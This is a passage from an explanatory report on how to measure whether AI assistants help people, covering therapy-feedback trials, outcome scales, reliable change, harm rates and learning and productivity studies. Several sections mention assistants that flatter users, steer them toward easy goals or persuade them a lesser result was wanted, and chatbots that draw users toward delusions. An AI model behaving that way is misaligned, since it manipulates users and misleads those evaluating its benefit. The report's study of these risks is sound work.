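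This doesn't show that AI feedback is as good as a therapist's. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that the AI is worse by no more than a preset margin, here 3.32 points (0.3 standard deviations). To establish this, the whole confidence interval must lie below 3.32, but it extends to 5.91. Hlynsson and colleagues planned for 480 participants but stopped early, which left them only a 50% to 60% chance of establishing non-inferiority. Only 96 of the 176 people in the feedback groups completed the final questionnaire, 48 for each source. Among them, the AI group did worse by 3.12 points after adjusting for starting scores, though this difference was not significant either.

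A more basic difficulty is that people who got feedback did no better than people who got none (fourth row of the table). If the feedback had little effect on symptoms, it could hardly matter who wrote it or who participants thought wrote it. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the comparison is uncertain because only 20 of the 44 people without feedback were measured at the end.

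The manipulation check suggests that the test of belief was also weak. At the end of treatment, participants rated where they thought their feedback had come from, on a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

| | Heard "human" | Heard "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| **Human feedback** | 58.3 | 30.4 |
| **AI feedback** | 34.8 | 22.3 |

On the same reading, the label moved participants' belief about the source by about 20 points, and the true source moved it by about 16. Participants could partly tell whether the messages came from a human or an AI, and those told that the AI's messages came from a human still leaned towards thinking they came from an AI. The trial therefore compared groups whose beliefs differed by only about a fifth of the range from certain it was a human to certain it was an AI. Participants gave these ratings after nine weeks, so how well they had done may have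 influenced their answers.

The result also may not apply to an AI working unsupervised, because a psychologist approved every message. It may not apply to people who dislike AI either, since the recruitment material mentioned AI and may have put them off. Hlynsson and colleagues registered the trial in April 2026, about eight months after screening began, so readers can't confirm from the public record that they chose the margin and the analyses before seeing any data. One of them, Carlbring, has received honoraria from OpenAI.

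In the trial, people's initial doubts about AI did not lead to an obviously worse result. Labels have a clearer effect on ratings. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The AI label lowered ratings of overall quality (d = 0.26), even though people rated advice that actually came from an AI as showing more understanding. A company that used only ratings to compare its assistant with human advisers could therefore find a disadvantage caused only by the label.

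### The ethics of false labels

In an ordinary placebo trial, patients know that they may get a placebo, and researchers withhold only which treatment each patient gets. In the crossed design, researchers lie to half of the participants. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, argue that such deception prevents people from making an informed choice about taking part, and may draw in people who would have refused had they known. It may also damage patients' trust in those who treat them. At the time, they knew of no trial that had used the design with patients rather than healthy volunteers.

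The American Psychological Association's rules allow deception if the study is valuable enough, no honest method would work and the deception doesn't hide pain or severe distress. Researchers must explain the deception to participants no later than the end of data collection. Miller and colleagues object that explaining it afterwards doesn't give people back the choice they should have had. They propose "authorized deception", in which the consent form states that researchers "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". The form also states that an ethics committee has checked that it describes the main risks accurately, and that participants will receive an explanation at the end.

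Hlynsson and colleagues followed much of this advice. Before enrolling, participants explicitly acknowledged that the researchers might mislead them, and the Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the procedure. After treatment, the researchers offered to reveal who had written the feedback. Only about 20% of participants wanted to know, so most of those who had been misled presumably never learned the truth. Respecting that choice is defensible, but it falls short of the full explanation that Miller and colleagues recommend.

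Warning people that they may be misled gives them reason to doubt the label, which may be one reason why belief shifted so little in this trial. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which a general warning about deception made no difference to students' anxiety about electric shocks that never came, but that experiment lasted a single session. Patients who read feedback for nine weeks have much longer to become suspicious.

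### When researchers have a favourite

Researchers have expectations too. In psychotherapy research, a preference for one treatment is called allegiance, and its clearest sign is that the researcher invented the treatment. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) compared trials with and without such signs in 30 meta-analyses covering 240 trials. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a good outcome with and without treatment, was 1.31 times as large in trials with signs of allegiance (95% interval 1.03 to 1.66). Where neutral researchers found an odds ratio of 2, researchers with an allegiance would typically find about 2.6.

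Multiplying the natural logarithm of 1.31 by 0.55 gives an effect size of about 0.15, three quarters of the assistant's advantage over the sham in the invented trial. The ratio was 2.39 when a researcher had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, though the interval ran from 1.15 to 4.99. But 12 of the 30 meta-analyses showed an effect in the opposite direction, and trials of cognitive behavioural therapy showed no significant effect.

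A link between allegiance and results doesn't prove bias, because researchers may come to favour a therapy after seeing it work, or may deliver their own therapy better. However, *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* cites a meta-analysis by Munder and colleagues in which the link was stronger in weaker studies. This suggests that allegiance affects results partly through poor methods, such as a carelessly delivered comparison treatment. Allegiance needn't involve dishonesty, and *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes it as an ordinary tendency to believe in one's own ideas.

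In several of the main trials, including those of Therabot and the break-up chatbot *overit*, developers tested their own assistants. Dragioti and colleagues excluded web-based treatments, so their figures may not apply to these trials. One source of bias is weaker with software, because a developer can't inspire a chatbot as a supervisor might inspire a therapist. But the developer can still choose a weak comparison group, write a dull sham or report the most flattering of several outcomes. Developers of commercial assistants also have a financial interest in the result.

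Preregistration guards against selective reporting. Researchers publish their planned main outcome, sample size and analysis before collecting data, so that readers can check whether they changed anything. But a developer can still preregister a comparison that the assistant is bound to win.

Blinding the assessors helps keep researchers' hopes from influencing the measurements. Pitre and colleagues cite a study in which unblinded assessors found effects 0.2 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reviewed 52 recent trials in leading journals. Researchers reported that the assessors were blind in 44 of these trials, but explained how in only 27. Common methods were to remind participants not to reveal their treatment and to bring in a new assessor if a participant did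 reveal it. Some teams recorded interviews so that a second person could score them with the revealing parts removed.

Half of the 52 trials used self-report questionnaires as their main outcome. A blinded assessor helps much less in these trials, because participants rate themselves and often know which treatment they had. *Navigating blinding challenges in complex intervention trials* recommends adding outcomes that someone else can judge blind. In the invented trial, a clinician could interview everyone by phone about their symptoms without knowing who had the assistant. This would remove the effect of the clinician's expectations on the scores, but not the effect of the users' expectations, because the clinician would still depend on what users chose to report.

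The strongest check on allegiance is a trial by a team with no stake in the result. This should be easier for assistants than for therapies, because a second team can run the same software without training therapists, and if the developer's trial found a better result, better delivery would be an unlikely explanation. But the software has to stay the same. Hlynsson and colleagues switched to a newer OpenAI model after the first weeks of their trial, and a team repeating a study a year later might find that the original model was no longer available.

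## Validated outcome scales and reliable change

A trial with a fair comparison group and a convincing sham can still give misleading results if it measures the outcome badly. Researchers therefore prefer validated outcome scales, which are questionnaires or tests that earlier studies have shown to measure what they are meant to measure, give consistent results, and detect change. Three short scales suit trials of assistants.

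The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression, including low mood, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. People report how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The GAD-7 works the same way for seven symptoms of anxiety, such as nervousness and uncontrollable worry, and its total score ranges from 0 to 21.

The WHO-5 measures well-being instead of symptoms. It has five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed" and "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". People score each from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and researchers multiply the total by four to get a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. WHO (2024) suggests that a score below 50 indicates poor well-being. The scale exists in more than 30 languages, according to *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index* (2015).

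Users would have to know how they would have been without the assistant to answer "Was this helpful?" accurately. They only have to remember the last two weeks to fill in the PHQ-9, and none of its questions mentions a treatment. People in every group can therefore answer it, and researchers can compare the groups instead of relying on users to judge the assistant's effect.

Luettgau and colleagues used both kinds of question. At follow-up, they asked people, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Those who had followed GPT-4o's advice on a personal problem rated this about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large among people who had talked about their hobbies, and the well-being questionnaires showed no lasting difference between the groups. Without these comparisons, a reader might have concluded from the ratings that advice on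 personal problems works.

### Reliability, validity and sensitivity to change

A reliable scale gives similar scores when nothing has changed. One measure of reliability is internal consistency, or how closely people's answers to different questions rise and fall together. Researchers usually summarise it as Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect. Another measure is test-retest reliability, the correlation between scores from the same people a short time apart.

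Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested the scale on 6,000 patients at 15 clinics in the United States. Alpha was 0.89 in general clinics and 0.86 in obstetrics and gynaecology clinics. Mental health professionals also asked 580 of the patients the same questions by phone within 48 hours, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84. *Charting the course of depression care* pooled eight studies and found a similar average, 0.82, though results varied a lot between studies. For the GAD-7, *Patient-Provider Matching, Engagement, and Outcomes of a Digital Mental Health Treatment Platform* cites an alpha of 0.92.

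A scale can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also check its validity. In Kroenke and colleagues' study, the phone interviewers diagnosed patients without seeing their PHQ-9 scores. Patients with major depression averaged 17.1, those with a milder depressive disorder 10.4, and those with neither 3.3. As theory would predict, scores correlated most strongly with a general measure of mental health (0.73) and less strongly with bodily pain (0.33).

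Depression and well-being are related but distinct. *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Psychological Correlates in College Students* cites a correlation of −0.65 between the PHQ-9 and psychological well-being. Squaring this gives 42%, so more than half of the variation in one measure is unrelated to the other. An assistant could make users' days more interesting without relieving any symptoms, and a trial that used only the PHQ-9 would probably miss that benefit.

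The scale also has to register change. *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* (2004) followed 434 older adults in treatment for depression. After three months, their PHQ-9 scores had improved by 1.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.9 on an older 20-item scale. Changes in PHQ-9 scores also distinguished between patients who were still depressed, partly recovered or fully recovered according to separate interviews. The 1.3 improvement includes any recovery that would have happened without treatment.

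### When has one person's score really changed?

If a user's PHQ-9 score falls from 15 to 11, the user may have improved, or may have answered a few questions differently by chance. Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published the reliable change index in 1991, and it became the standard way to judge this.

It starts from the assumption that every score is a true score plus random error. A reliability of 0.84 means that 84% of the variance in people's scores comes from real differences between them and the other 16% from error. If the standard deviation is 5, as in the invented trial, the variance is 25 and the error variance is 0.16 × 25 = 4. The square root of 4 gives the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one score:

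standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 5 × √0.16 = 2.0 points.

A change is the difference between two scores, and each has its own error. If the errors are independent, their variances add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so the standard error of a difference is √8 = 2.83 points. The index is the person's change divided by this figure:

reliable change index = (later score − earlier score) ÷ 2.83.

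If the true score hasn't moved, the index will fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Researchers therefore count a change as reliable only if it exceeds 1.96 × 2.83 = 5.5 points. PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so the change must be at least 6 points. The user who went from 15 to 11 has an index of −1.41, so that change does not count as reliable.

The threshold for reliable change depends on the reliability estimate researchers use. *Charting the course of depression care* gives a confidence interval for reliability of 0.74 to 0.90. With a standard deviation of 5, a person's score would have to change by 8 points if reliability were 0.74, but by only 5 if it were 0.90. A reliable change also may not last or be caused by the treatment, since people who sign up in a bad week may improve enough to pass the threshold without help.

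In the invented trial, the average change is 6 points for the assistant's users and 5 for the sham's. If individual changes follow a bell curve around those averages, with a standard deviation of 5, about 54% of the assistant's users and 46% of the sham's improve reliably. A company could truthfully report that more than half of its users had reliably improved, but the difference between the assistant and the sham would account for only about 8 reliable improvements per 100 users.

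### Reliable, noticeable or below the cut-off

McAleavey (2022), in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, points out that the reliable change index shows only that a person's true change was probably not zero. That change may be too small to matter to the patient, though researchers sometimes assume that a reliable change does matter. Many people with substantial changes will also fall short of the threshold.

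Researchers have to ask patients to find out what matters to them. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, interviewed 400 patients from British general practices four times, two weeks apart. Each time, the patients filled in the PHQ-9 and said whether they felt better, the same or worse than at the last visit. A fall of about 2 points best separated those who felt better from those who felt the same.

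*Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) used data from two trials with 1,122 patients to find the improvement in score at which a patient has an even chance of reporting feeling better. The average was 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, but it depended heavily on patients' starting scores. Patients who started at 10 on the PHQ-9 needed to improve by 3 points, while those who started at 24 needed to improve by 11.

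The smallest change that patients notice is therefore often too small to distinguish from measurement error in one person. Some published thresholds for important change are based only on measurement error. *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* gives 5 points as the minimal clinically important difference, but this figure is two standard errors of measurement and doesn't draw on what patients found important. England's NHS talking therapy services use 6 points for the PHQ-9 and 4 for the GAD-7, which also come from Jacobson and Truax's method.

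A third standard is whether the patient has crossed a clinical cut-off, usually a score of 10 on the PHQ-9. The table shows three people who each meet only one of the three standards.

| PHQ-9 score before and after | Reliable change (at least 6 points) | Even chance of feeling better | Falls below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 16 | Yes | No (needs 11 points) | No |
| 15 to 10 | No | Yes (needs 5 points) | No |
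| 10 to 9 | No | No (needs 3 points) | Yes |

The choice between reliable change and a cut-off makes a large difference to published results. In May 2026, NHS England reported that 68.6% of eligible patients in its talking therapy services had reliably improved, but 50.7% of those who started above a cut-off had recovered, meaning that they finished below it. *Incentives in Healthcare Systems* notes that reliable change counts improvements in people who remain unwell, which the cut-off doesn't.

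A score of 10 or more is also not a diagnosis. Kroenke and colleagues found that this cut-off identified 88% of patients with major depression, but only 36 of the 103 interviewed patients who scored 10 or more had it. Another 34 had a milder depressive disorder, and 33 had neither.

All three standards apply to one person's scores over time, so we can't use them to judge whether the invented assistant's average 1-point advantage over the sham is worthwhile. Every user could have gained one point without anyone noticing, or one user in six could have gained 6 points while the rest gained nothing. Reporting the share of each group that reaches a threshold helps distinguish these cases.

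### How self-report can fail

People can still answer a validated questionnaire the way they think researchers want them to. Each step on a PHQ-9 question is worth one point, so the hypothetical assistant's whole advantage could come from each user shifting one answer by one step out of politeness.

The standards people use to rate their symptoms can also change, which researchers call response shift. Someone who has felt low for years may regard that as normal and report few symptoms. After a month of talking about their mood, they may recognise how bad it was, and their score may get worse although they feel the same. A score can also improve when nothing else has, if a person comes to think of bad sleep as normal.

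One check is to ask people at the end of a trial to rate how they were at the start. Suppose a user scores 14 before and 10 afterwards, but later rates their starting point as 18. By the user's present standard, the improvement is 8 points instead of 4. This check is rough because people remember past moods poorly and may exaggerate how bad things were to feel they have made progress.

Healthy users often score too low to show reliable improvement, which is called a floor effect. In Kroenke and colleagues' interviews, 73% of patients with no depressive disorder scored between 0 and 4. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* reports an average of 2.95 in a large sample. Someone who scores 3 can improve by at most 3 points, which is too few to count as reliable improvement, but they can still get reliably worse. Kounali and colleagues also found that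 scores tracked people's own sense of improvement poorly when symptoms were mild. Among people who felt better, only 35% of those with mild symptoms had improved by more than the threshold, compared with at least 60% of those with more severe symptoms.

A trial of a general assistant will mostly recruit people who aren't depressed. The WHO-5 should suit them better than a depression scale because it measures how often people feel good. Many of them still don't wake up "fresh and rested" every day, so their scores have room to improve.

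An assistant may also teach its users to describe themselves more favourably. One PHQ-9 question is about "feeling bad about yourself", including feeling like a failure or having let your family down. If a sycophantic assistant keeps telling users that they did nothing wrong, their answers to this question may improve. That could be a benefit, since feeling less worthless is part of recovering from depression. But the users could also just be repeating how the assistant describes them, which the comparison group wouldn't have learned to do.

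The bias could run in the other direction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) mentions a concern that sycophantic replies may encourage people to see themselves as patients. These users might report more symptoms without having more. To look for either effect, researchers could check whether scores change mainly on the question about self-worth while the answers about sleep, appetite and energy stay the same. That pattern wouldn't prove that only the users' language had changed, but it would be a reason to look for other evidence.

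### Evidence from outside the questionnaire

Researchers can ask someone who knows the user, such as a partner or close friend, whether things have improved, for example after a quarrel. This person's view is valuable because the assistant never spoke to them. But informants see only part of the user's life, and they may know about the trial and hope it works.

The person providing help is a poor judge of whether it is working. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues cite research in which therapists were less likely than their patients to recognise that treatment was failing, and tended to rate themselves as above average. An AI assistant's summary of a user's progress would be at least as hard to trust as a therapist's, especially if its developers had trained it to be encouraging.

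Behaviour is harder to exaggerate than mood. Researchers can count days off work, appointments kept or messages sent to friends, preferably from records rather than memory. These counts can't simply replace a depression scale, because they depend on many things besides depression. In Kroenke and colleagues' study, PHQ-9 scores correlated at 0.39 with days of disability and only 0.24 with visits to a doctor. A trial that finds a modest effect on mood might therefore find no effect on either.

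In a blinded interview, the clinician still relies on what the person reports, but can ask for examples. If someone says they have been sociable, the clinician can ask whom they saw last week. The clinician also applies roughly the same standard to everyone at the start and end of the trial, which should reduce the effect of response shift. Interviews are expensive, so a large trial might interview a random sample from each group and check whether the difference between groups is similar to the difference on the questionnaire.

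### People who get worse

An average can hide people whom a treatment harms. In the invented trial, the assistant group would improve by 6 points on average if all 200 people improved by 6, but also if 180 improved by about 7.3 and the other 20 got worse by 6.

Some people get worse during any treatment. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* pooled 38 trials and estimated that 6% of young people deteriorated reliably during therapy, compared with 13% in the control groups. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* studied online programs that adults with depression work through alone, a treatment closer to an AI assistant. Among 3,805 people in 13 trials, 5.8% of those with a program deteriorated, compared with 9.1% of those without.

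These figures measure deterioration, which means that a patient ended up worse than they started. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues cite Wampold and Imel's point that the treatment has harmed such a patient only if it caused the decline. The control groups show how many people would have got worse anyway. On average, then, both kinds of treatment prevented more deterioration than they caused. They may still have harmed some people while protecting more, and the totals can't show how many were harmed.

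McAleavey argues that the reliable change index makes deterioration look rarer than it is. The young people in therapy improved by an average of 2.23 standard errors of a difference. If their changes follow a bell curve, the reported rates imply a standard deviation of 2.70 in the same units. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, and removing it leaves √(2.70² − 1²) = 2.50 for the true changes. With that average and spread, 19% of the young people would have got worse. The same method gives 36% for the control groups.

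The 19% includes people who got worse by a tiny amount, and it depends on assuming a bell curve, as McAleavey acknowledges. It is still a useful correction, because a trial's finding that 6% of people reliably deteriorated doesn't mean the other 94% were no worse off. In these trials, 40% of the treated patients changed too little to count as either better or worse.

The available deterioration rates may not be typical. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018) urges caution because only a small proportion of trials report deterioration.

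Luettgau and colleagues measured deterioration with two-question versions of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, each scored from 0 to 6. They counted a rise of at least 2 points as reliable deterioration, and they also counted people whose scores rose from below the clinical threshold of 3 to 3 or above. By these measures, roughly 6% to 8% of people in every condition, including the one where people talked about hobbies, got worse between the start of the trial and the follow-up.

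The similar rates suggest that most of this was ordinary fluctuation, and the trial found no sign that discussing personal problems with GPT-4o made more people worse. It could have missed a modest increase, because with about 240 people in the hobby group and 1,950 in the advice groups, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points. The trial also used a second model to screen GPT-4o's replies and have it rewrite any that looked harmful, a safeguard that most assistants lack. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

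Most trials of assistants are too small to compare deterioration rates. Reliably detecting a difference between 6% and 9% takes about 1,200 people per group, six times as many as in the invented trial. Rare harms are even harder to detect. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress, such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. At that rate, a group of 200 would include 0.3 cases on average. Even if nobody in the group came to severe harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

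Symptom scales can also miss harms. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 viewpoint article, describes a minority of chatbot users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It also mentions compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can happen even when no single reply is unsafe. The PHQ-9 has questions on sleep and suicidal thoughts but none on delusions, so a user who became convinced they had a special mission might feel wonderful and score better.

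Alexander Rozental and colleagues developed the Negative Effects Questionnaire to measure the negative effects of psychotherapy. It lists 32 unwanted experiences, including new symptoms, hopelessness, shame about being in treatment and dependence on the therapist. For each one, people report whether it happened, how badly it affected them, and whether they think the treatment or something else caused it.

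The questionnaire can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure with a symptom scale. But judging what caused a bad experience is difficult for the same reason as judging whether an assistant helped. Researchers should therefore also give the list of experiences to the comparison group and compare how often each one occurs. For an assistant, they would need to adapt some items, such as by asking about dependence on the assistant instead of a therapist, and add others, such as seeing friends less.

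Nobody yet knows how often assistants harm their users' mental health. Diel and colleagues' review, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, covers 119 articles on possible harms. Of the 29 on chatbots used for mental health support, 18 tested how chatbots responded to invented prompts or scenarios. Such tests can show that a chatbot sometimes gives a dangerous answer, but not how often real users receive one or how it affects them. The review concludes that it remains unclear how often most of these harms occur and how they affect users. It included only research on harms, so it can't show whether they outweigh the benefits.

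Diel and colleagues write that randomised trials of harm are often unethical and that they found none. Their review does describe a randomised trial with 981 people, in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, possibly because people who are struggling use chatbots more. In a study of 3,843 adolescents, also in the review, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression.

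It would be wrong to assign people to an assistant that researchers expect to hurt them. But every trial that tests for a benefit can also count the people who got worse in each group. Later reviews could combine the counts from trials that are too small on their own.

### Choosing an outcome when users want different things

Researchers need to name one primary outcome before a trial begins. If they test ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level and the assistant has no effect, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Choosing one outcome is hard when the trial tests a general assistant, which may help one person sleep, another find a job and a third make up with a friend.

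One option is to give every participant a broad well-being scale such as the WHO-5. Its results are easy to compare between trials, and it is hard to argue that well-being doesn't matter. But solving one problem may barely change a person's general well-being, so the trial needs more people to detect an effect. Another option is to study one aim at a time with a specific measure, such as a skill test for people who want to learn something. That gives clearer answers, but about fewer users.

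Researchers can also let people define their own outcome. In the trial that Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues describe, patients wrote down their main problems before therapy. One man's first entry was "I feel torn between being an artist and having a real job", a problem that no standard symptom scale covers.

Goal-attainment scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968, turns such aims into scores that researchers can compare. Before treatment, each person chooses a few goals and describes five possible results for each, concretely enough that a stranger could judge which one occurred. The table shows an example for someone who has quarrelled with a friend.

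| Score | Result after eight weeks |
|---|---|
| −2 | We have stopped speaking |
| −1 | We exchange only brief messages |
| 0 (expected) | We have met and talked about the quarrel |
| +1 | We meet about once a month |
| +2 | We meet as often as we did before |

Researchers then combine each person's goals into one score. For n equally important goals, the usual formula is

score = 50 + 10 × (sum of the goal scores) ÷ √(0.7n + 0.3n²).

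The 0.3 is an assumed correlation between the scores on a person's goals, and a total of 50 means the person did as well as expected overall. Someone with three goals who scores +1, +1 and 0 gets 50 + 20 ÷ √4.8, or about 59. Researchers can then compare the average scores of the two groups, even though one person wanted to repair a friendship and another wanted to sleep better.

People who set easy goals will score well whatever happens, so everyone should set their goals before randomisation, which spreads cautious and ambitious people roughly evenly across the groups. A trained person should help write the goals, because an assistant might steer users towards ones it can easily help them reach. Someone who doesn't know which group each person was in should judge the results, using evidence such as a diary or a call to a friend where possible. Nobody should rewrite the goals during the trial,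 because a flattering assistant could then persuade users that a lesser result was what they had wanted.

For a general assistant, goal attainment is a reasonable primary outcome for testing whether people get what they came for, but the WHO-5 is better for testing whether their lives improve. Measuring both makes sense because people can achieve goals that do them no good, as a user might by getting a friend to admit fault and losing the friendship.

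## Measuring benefit in learning, work and health decisions

Researchers mostly have to rely on people's own reports of their mood, but much of the help people ask assistants for has results that someone else can check. A teacher can mark an algebra exam, and doctors can judge whether someone with a sudden, severe headache was right to stay at home.

An outcome of this kind measures benefit only if the score doesn't depend on the user's impression of the assistant. If the user wants to gain a skill, researchers must also test them without the assistant, because a score achieved with its help partly measures the assistant's skill. The test must also be reliable and valid.

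### School mathematics with and without the assistant

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Independent graders marked both the practice and the exam using the teachers' marking scheme.

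Only the practice differed between classes. Some students had only their textbook and notes, while others also had GPT Base or GPT Tutor. GPT Base was a chat window much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor used the same model, GPT-4, but its instructions included the solution to each problem, common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer.

The table shows average scores out of 100. The figures for the two chatbots are the textbook group's average plus the estimated difference.

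| | Practice | Exam without AI | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Textbook and notes** | 28 | 32 | |
| **GPT Base** | 42 | 27 | They had done no worse in the exam and learned no less |
| **GPT Tutor** | 65 | 32 | They had done better in the exam |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and had no detectable effect on exam scores. Both groups of users were too optimistic, and a trial that ended after the practice would also have overestimated the benefit.

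Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" GPT Base answered correctly only about half the time, but its errors don't seem to be the main problem, because students' exam scores didn't drop clearly more on problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong.

### Newer trials of learning

That trial was run in 2023, and later trials have mostly had more encouraging results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including coaches that asked students questions and role-plays with simulated clients or colleagues. The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which would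 wait a term.

Scores on exams that students took without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with the tools (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). Engagement did not detectably change, and neither did ratings in the usual end-of-course evaluations (−0.11, interval −0.31 to 0.10), so a university that judged the tools by those ratings would have missed the benefit.

When the researchers asked students about the tools, 16 times as many said the tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse. Their answers agree with the exam results but are weak evidence, because only 41% of the students replied and GPT Tutor's users had also been positive without learning more.

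Li and colleagues credit the better result to letting instructors design the tools. That is plausible, as most of the tools required students to attempt a problem before getting an answer. But the students were also older than those in Turkey, the models were newer, and the trial was too small to show which tools worked.

Other recent trials had similar results. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring with human tutoring and no tutoring, using tests modelled on the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. Students gained about equally from AI and human tutors, with differences smaller than 0.25 standard deviations treated as equivalent. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British students who revised science with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual, although 31% of students missed the final test.

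Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, pooled 14 earlier studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. In their own experiment, users estimated the benefit fairly accurately. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later.

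The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second. After the second test, students in that group estimated that AI had raised their scores by 3.0 points on average. Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points.

The match may be partly luck. The interval around the 3.9 points runs from about 0 to 8, and an average can be accurate even when most individual guesses are wrong. Both groups thought they had got about 37% of the questions right, but the true figure was 51%. It isn't obvious why these students judged AI's effect so much better than the students in Turkey, who had also just taken an exam without it. They may have had more experience with AI, since more than 80% of students at their college already used it.

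### Finishing a task and learning from it

Practice and exam scores can move in opposite directions because the practice score measures how well the student and the assistant did the task together, while the exam score measures what the student can now do alone.

Contractor and Reyes found the same split among their essay writers. They used chat logs to separate students who had AI do the work from those who had it explain things. The first group's essays were 1.50 standard deviations better than those of students without AI while AI was available, and 0.14 worse a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. For the second group, the differences were 0.09 and 0.23, and neither was clearly different from zero.

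Only 9% of the AI users handed over the work entirely, probably about half a dozen students, and they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with. Randomised evidence is more convincing. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that gave learners the same AI tool but steered some of them towards using it for help instead of answers. One of these compared GPT Tutor with GPT Base. In four of the six, the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

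Many users reasonably just want a task done. Someone who needs to dispute a single parking fine has little reason to become good at writing appeals. In this case, researchers should judge the letter written with the assistant's help, since it would not be useful to test how well the person writes letters without it.

The figures from Turkey give a rough idea of when the trade is worthwhile. GPT Base added 13.7 points when students had it and cost them 5.4 when they didn't. If they could use it for a share p of later problems, the average gain over never using it would be

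13.7p − 5.4(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above 0.28. On this reckoning, a student who will have the assistant for half of all later problems comes out ahead. But a student who practises without it can still use it afterwards, and so can have the help without losing the skill.

Users who want only the finished task take a greater risk when they have to check the assistant's work. GPT Base was wrong about half the time, and a student who can't solve a problem can't tell when its answer is wrong. The same concern applies to people still learning a job. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar software library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. They also cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

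### How fast experienced developers work

For someone who already has the skill, the main benefit may be saved time. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, tested whether AI saves software developers time in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI. Because the tasks were defined beforehand, developers couldn't appear more productive with AI just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

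The measure was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without it) − 1.

Before the tasks, developers expected AI to cut completion time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But they misjudged how much AI changed their times, which they could never observe because they did each task only once.

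The developers also reported their own task times, but the researchers worked out AI's effect by comparing times between tasks rather than relying on developers' impressions of whether it helped. They checked the reported times against screen recordings. Any bias in those times would probably have favoured AI, since the developers thought it was helping.

In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. This may be why they took longer. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

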